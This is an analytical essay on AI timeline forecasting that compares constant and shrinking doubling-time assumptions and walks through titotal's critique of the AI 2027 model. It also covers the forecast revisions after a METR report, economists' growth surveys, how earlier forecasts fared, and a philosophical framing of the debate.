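Suppose some AI capability now doubles every four months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will have doubled 20 times, a roughly million-fold increase. The answer depends mostly on how the doubling time changes.

| Number of doublings | Each takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Each takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
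| 3 (8-fold) | 12 months | 10.8 months | 13.2 months |
| 10 (about 1,000-fold) | 40 months | 26 months | 64 months |
| 20 (about a million-fold) | 80 months | 35 months | 229 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 40 months | never |

In the growth law, these paths have exponents of 1, about 1.15 and about 0.86. Despite these small differences, the time to 20 doublings ranges from just under three years to 19 years. After 12 months, the capability has grown 8-fold on the first path, about 10-fold on the second and about 7-fold on the third. Measurements of AI are rarely good enough to distinguish these, so a year of data would hardly help to identify the path.

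The same choice arises with real data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 185 days, a year holds about two doublings, so the fall from 185 to 135 could mean that each doubling was taking about 15% less time than the last. If that continued, time horizons would become infinite about two and a half years later. But the fall could also be a single change to a faster steady rate, or partly noise, in which case time horizons would never become infinite.

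### The curve behind "AI 2027"

The best-known forecast to use a shrinking doubling time accompanied "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, which its authors thought plausible but earlier than their median forecasts. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, examines the model behind the dates.

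The model estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", which can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler version starts from the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the task length that would amount to superhuman coding, with Eli Lifland choosing ten years and a colleague a month and a half. The forecasters put about 40% probability on task length doubling every 4.5 months, and another 40% on a super-exponential curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then moved all the dates earlier to allow for AI's help with research.

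If we leave out that last step and count in working hours, the lower threshold is 10 doublings away and the higher one about 16. Reaching them takes 45 and 73 months with a constant doubling time, but 29 and 37 months on the super-exponential curve. Making the threshold 80 times higher therefore delays the date by more than two years in the first case and less than eight months in the second. So the super-exponential curve brings the date forward and also makes it depend much less on how capable AI has to be, which people could reasonably dispute.

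titotal traces this to the infinity built into the curve. It always arrives after the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, here 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, wherever the curve starts. A Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

The forecasters' main argument for the curve was that long tasks differ from each other less than short ones do. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, because it requires few new skills. titotal doubts this even for people, because an amateur can often finish a week-long programming job by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs someone experienced. AI systems also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn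 from.

titotal also found that the model's "exponential" case was not exponential, because the allowance for AI's help made it accelerate too. Run backwards, that allowance implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the model's own forecasters had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

To show how little the data constrained the answer, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by weighting some data points more than others. titotal endorses none of them.

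| Assumed path | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's super-exponential curve, with AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time, at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth rate that rises slowly | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling time, at the rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
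| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

Later results rule out some of these. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026 and was on course for about six by year-end. The two fastest curves required a horizon of about 250 working hours by mid-2026, which was far too high. The rate since 2019, one doubling every seven months, was too slow. At that rate, going from 15 minutes to three hours would have taken 25 months, but it took about 14.

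But the results do not establish whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. The same increase takes 16 months with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, and 14 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Companies release models too irregularly for a two-month difference to be strong evidence for either path.

### The authors' reply

In a reply posted below titotal's critique, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had used to publicise the forecast did not represent the forecasting model's typical results. They also dropped an argument that the shrinking delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it was evidence of acceleration. As titotal had shown, the shrinking delay was evidence against it, because it makes progress look faster than it is.

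They kept the super-exponential curve, to which Lifland had given a 45% probability. He thinks the case for it is strongest at very long horizons, since going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. They wrote that without the curve, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the probability would still be above 10%. They also defended the model as the "least bad" available and said it was not yet feasible to test every part against data.

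titotal answered by looking at the steep end of the curve, where AI's horizon goes from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. Even an AI that works 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish a thousand-year task. It is hard to see what developers could change in five weeks to make AI reliable at tasks ten times longer still.

I think titotal is right about the steep end and that the 10% figure had almost no support, but neither point shows that the doubling time is constant. Lifland's point about long tasks is plausible, but nobody had data on tasks of that length. The 45% probability was a judgement about the shape of progress, which the model used to calculate dates.

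The group later came close to accepting this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they acknowledged that disagreement about whether the trend in time horizons is super-exponential can lead to "vastly different predictions". They came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. This avoids choosing a time horizon but still needs an assumed path, because they estimate how long the speed-up takes to double and extend that trend until the speed-up reaches the level they associate with automated coding.

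### Forecasts after METR's report

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in response within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

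They now forecast, using several methods, when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of this happening before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

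| What the method extends | Assumed path | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | Straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Recent trend continues | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extra help from each point on a capability index | Each point adds a growing percentage | July or December 2027 |
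| The group's full model, matched to METR's estimate | Automation speeds up further automation | February 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Self-sustaining software loop | during 2027 |

These paths have quite different shapes, but their dates all fall within about a year and a half, whereas titotal's six curves ranged from 2026 to never. The range is narrower because the target is now much closer, if the recent measurements are right. In the doubling example, the paths were only a few months apart after three doublings but many years apart after 20. When the target is close, the current speed and the definition of the target matter more than the shape of the path.

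The agreement among the six dates is still weaker evidence than it might seem, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. If the true speed-up were 1.3-fold, which METR said would not surprise it, several of the dates would move later together. Lifland and colleagues also could not firmly establish why their own model had been so wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the February date it produced.

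Extrapolating further from the same report, Cotra argues that better AI will speed up researchers more and more, and that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. A capability that is ten years away at the old speed of progress would be five years away if the speed immediately doubled and stayed there, but about two years and two months away if the speed then kept doubling every year.

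Even on that last path, the next 12 months would bring only about three years of progress at the old speed. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, it would have to be less than three years away at the old speed, or the speed would have to double more than once a year. METR's measurements cannot establish either condition because they cover only one change of speed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger change to his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He assumes a burst of progress, in which AI as good as the best human researchers makes many years of advances in one year.

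His evidence includes METR's report and the growing use of AI at OpenAI, where the heaviest-using tenth of researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. But AI's progress in mathematics influenced him most. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in September 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems, in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need only methods that work, not new theory, and that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

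He gives the transformer as an example of an advance that needed persistence more than new theory. Researchers had already identified its main ingredients, and he cites a friend who argues that someone could have combined them two years earlier. The example supports his forecast of a burst, but it is little evidence of how long the burst would last.

Not everyone who took METR's report seriously changed their forecast as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many of the revisions corrected an earlier failure to believe what AI companies had been saying. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date dramatically.

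### Economists' growth forecasts

Economists have given much lower forecasts, though mainly about a different quantity. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with excellent records) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year.

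The economists reached this figure even though they gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for economic growth was 3.5% a year. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would, but the United States last had a decade of faster growth in the 1990s.

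This is the steady path with a modest increase, and it makes the forecast almost insensitive to news about AI. If we treat the medians as averages, raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would add only about 0.4 percentage points to expected growth. An economist could accept everything in METR's report and hardly change the forecast, while someone who shares Erdil and Besiroglu's view that machines able to do every job could bring growth above 30% a year would have to change it enormously.

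The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons, which include slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they give weaker support for a forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050, twenty years after such machines have arrived. The economists were unsure about that case, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

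### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI than overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists, and it later checked their answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that language models scored significantly higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

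The largest errors concerned mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

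Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow, and he blames two mistakes about the shape of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, someone who expects equal gains predicts 6% and then 8%, while someone who expects it to keep doubling predicts 8% and then 16%. The second approach fits the early part of an S-curve much better. Todd had forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

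But forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median one-year forecasts were mostly accurate. Respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, although their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. The AI 2027 scenario overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

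If people know the current speed of progress but assume the wrong path, we would expect their forecasts to be good one year ahead and poor several years ahead. The record does not show that economists are wrong about growth. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. A forecaster who raises every estimate because past forecasts of AI progress were too low would be confusing AI progress with its economic effects, where the forecasting record is different.

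### A dispute about history or about facts?

Fisher and Severini think the main disagreement about AI's future is philosophical. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to arrive and change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much certainty its members claim.

| | Strong | Weak |
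|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | Transformation is likely if current trends continue (the philosopher Nick Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully make such long-range predictions (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Prediction is possible, but others use the wrong model (Modis) |

In their view, the camps disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and which of the three worlds technology is heading for. They believe science cannot prove any of the answers, so knowing more about how today's AI works would not end the dispute. They want historians and philosophers to join engineers in the debate.

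Fisher and Severini are also suspicious of expert surveys. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on such surveys instead of Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments. Fisher and Severini reply that many of those experts had probably absorbed the same ideas, so the surveys made old assumptions look scientific. In the surveys he used, about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and only 31% of the people invited had replied.

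This criticism is fair to those surveys but does not fit the newer ones well. If belief in a coming singularity had shaped the answers of the 1,000 researchers surveyed in 2024, they would probably not have put solving a Millennium Prize problem 30 years away. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. If respondents to the newer surveys inherited any assumption, it seems to have been one of steady progress.

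The revisions of November 2026 test the larger thesis. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues changed their dates because of a measurement that was very unlikely under their model. Patel shortened a forecast of most of a decade to at most four years, citing mathematical results and company data. Neither revision required a new view of what intelligence is or how history works. At least part of the dispute must therefore be empirical, and Fisher and Severini overstate their case if they mean that facts cannot change anyone's position.

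However, nearly everyone who changed their forecast was already a weak transformationalist. Before November, Patel expected superintelligence, and he then changed his mind about when it would arrive. It is not yet clear that new data have converted many people to weak transformationalism. A harder test of the thesis would be to repeat the economists' survey, which ended eight months before METR's report, and see whether the growth forecasts change.

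The economists' answers give the thesis some support. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. So even if they agreed about the technology, much of the dispute would remain. But the effect of capable AI on growth is also partly a factual question, since it depends on how easily machines replace people and how quickly companies adopt them. Evidence about this arrives more slowly than test scores do.

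Assumptions about history also affect how much people change their forecasts in response to the same fact. After METR's report, someone who expects compounding would bring their dates forward much more than someone who expects a steady pace. Someone who expects an S-curve might treat the speed-up as the steep middle of the curve, without raising their estimate of the eventual ceiling. All three could be reasoning correctly from the data and their own assumptions.

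Fisher and Severini add that believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. If companies and governments are sure that human-level AI is coming, each wants to build it first, and the race makes it more likely to arrive. Vinge had already listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would lead to superhuman intelligence.

A forecast of very fast progress need not have this effect. Lifland and colleagues used theirs to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their dates apply only if nobody slows development. That condition separates them from the strong transformationalists. People who think AI will transform the world in 2027 whatever anyone does have a reason to race, but if they think it will happen only if companies carry on as they are, they also have a reason to stop those companies.
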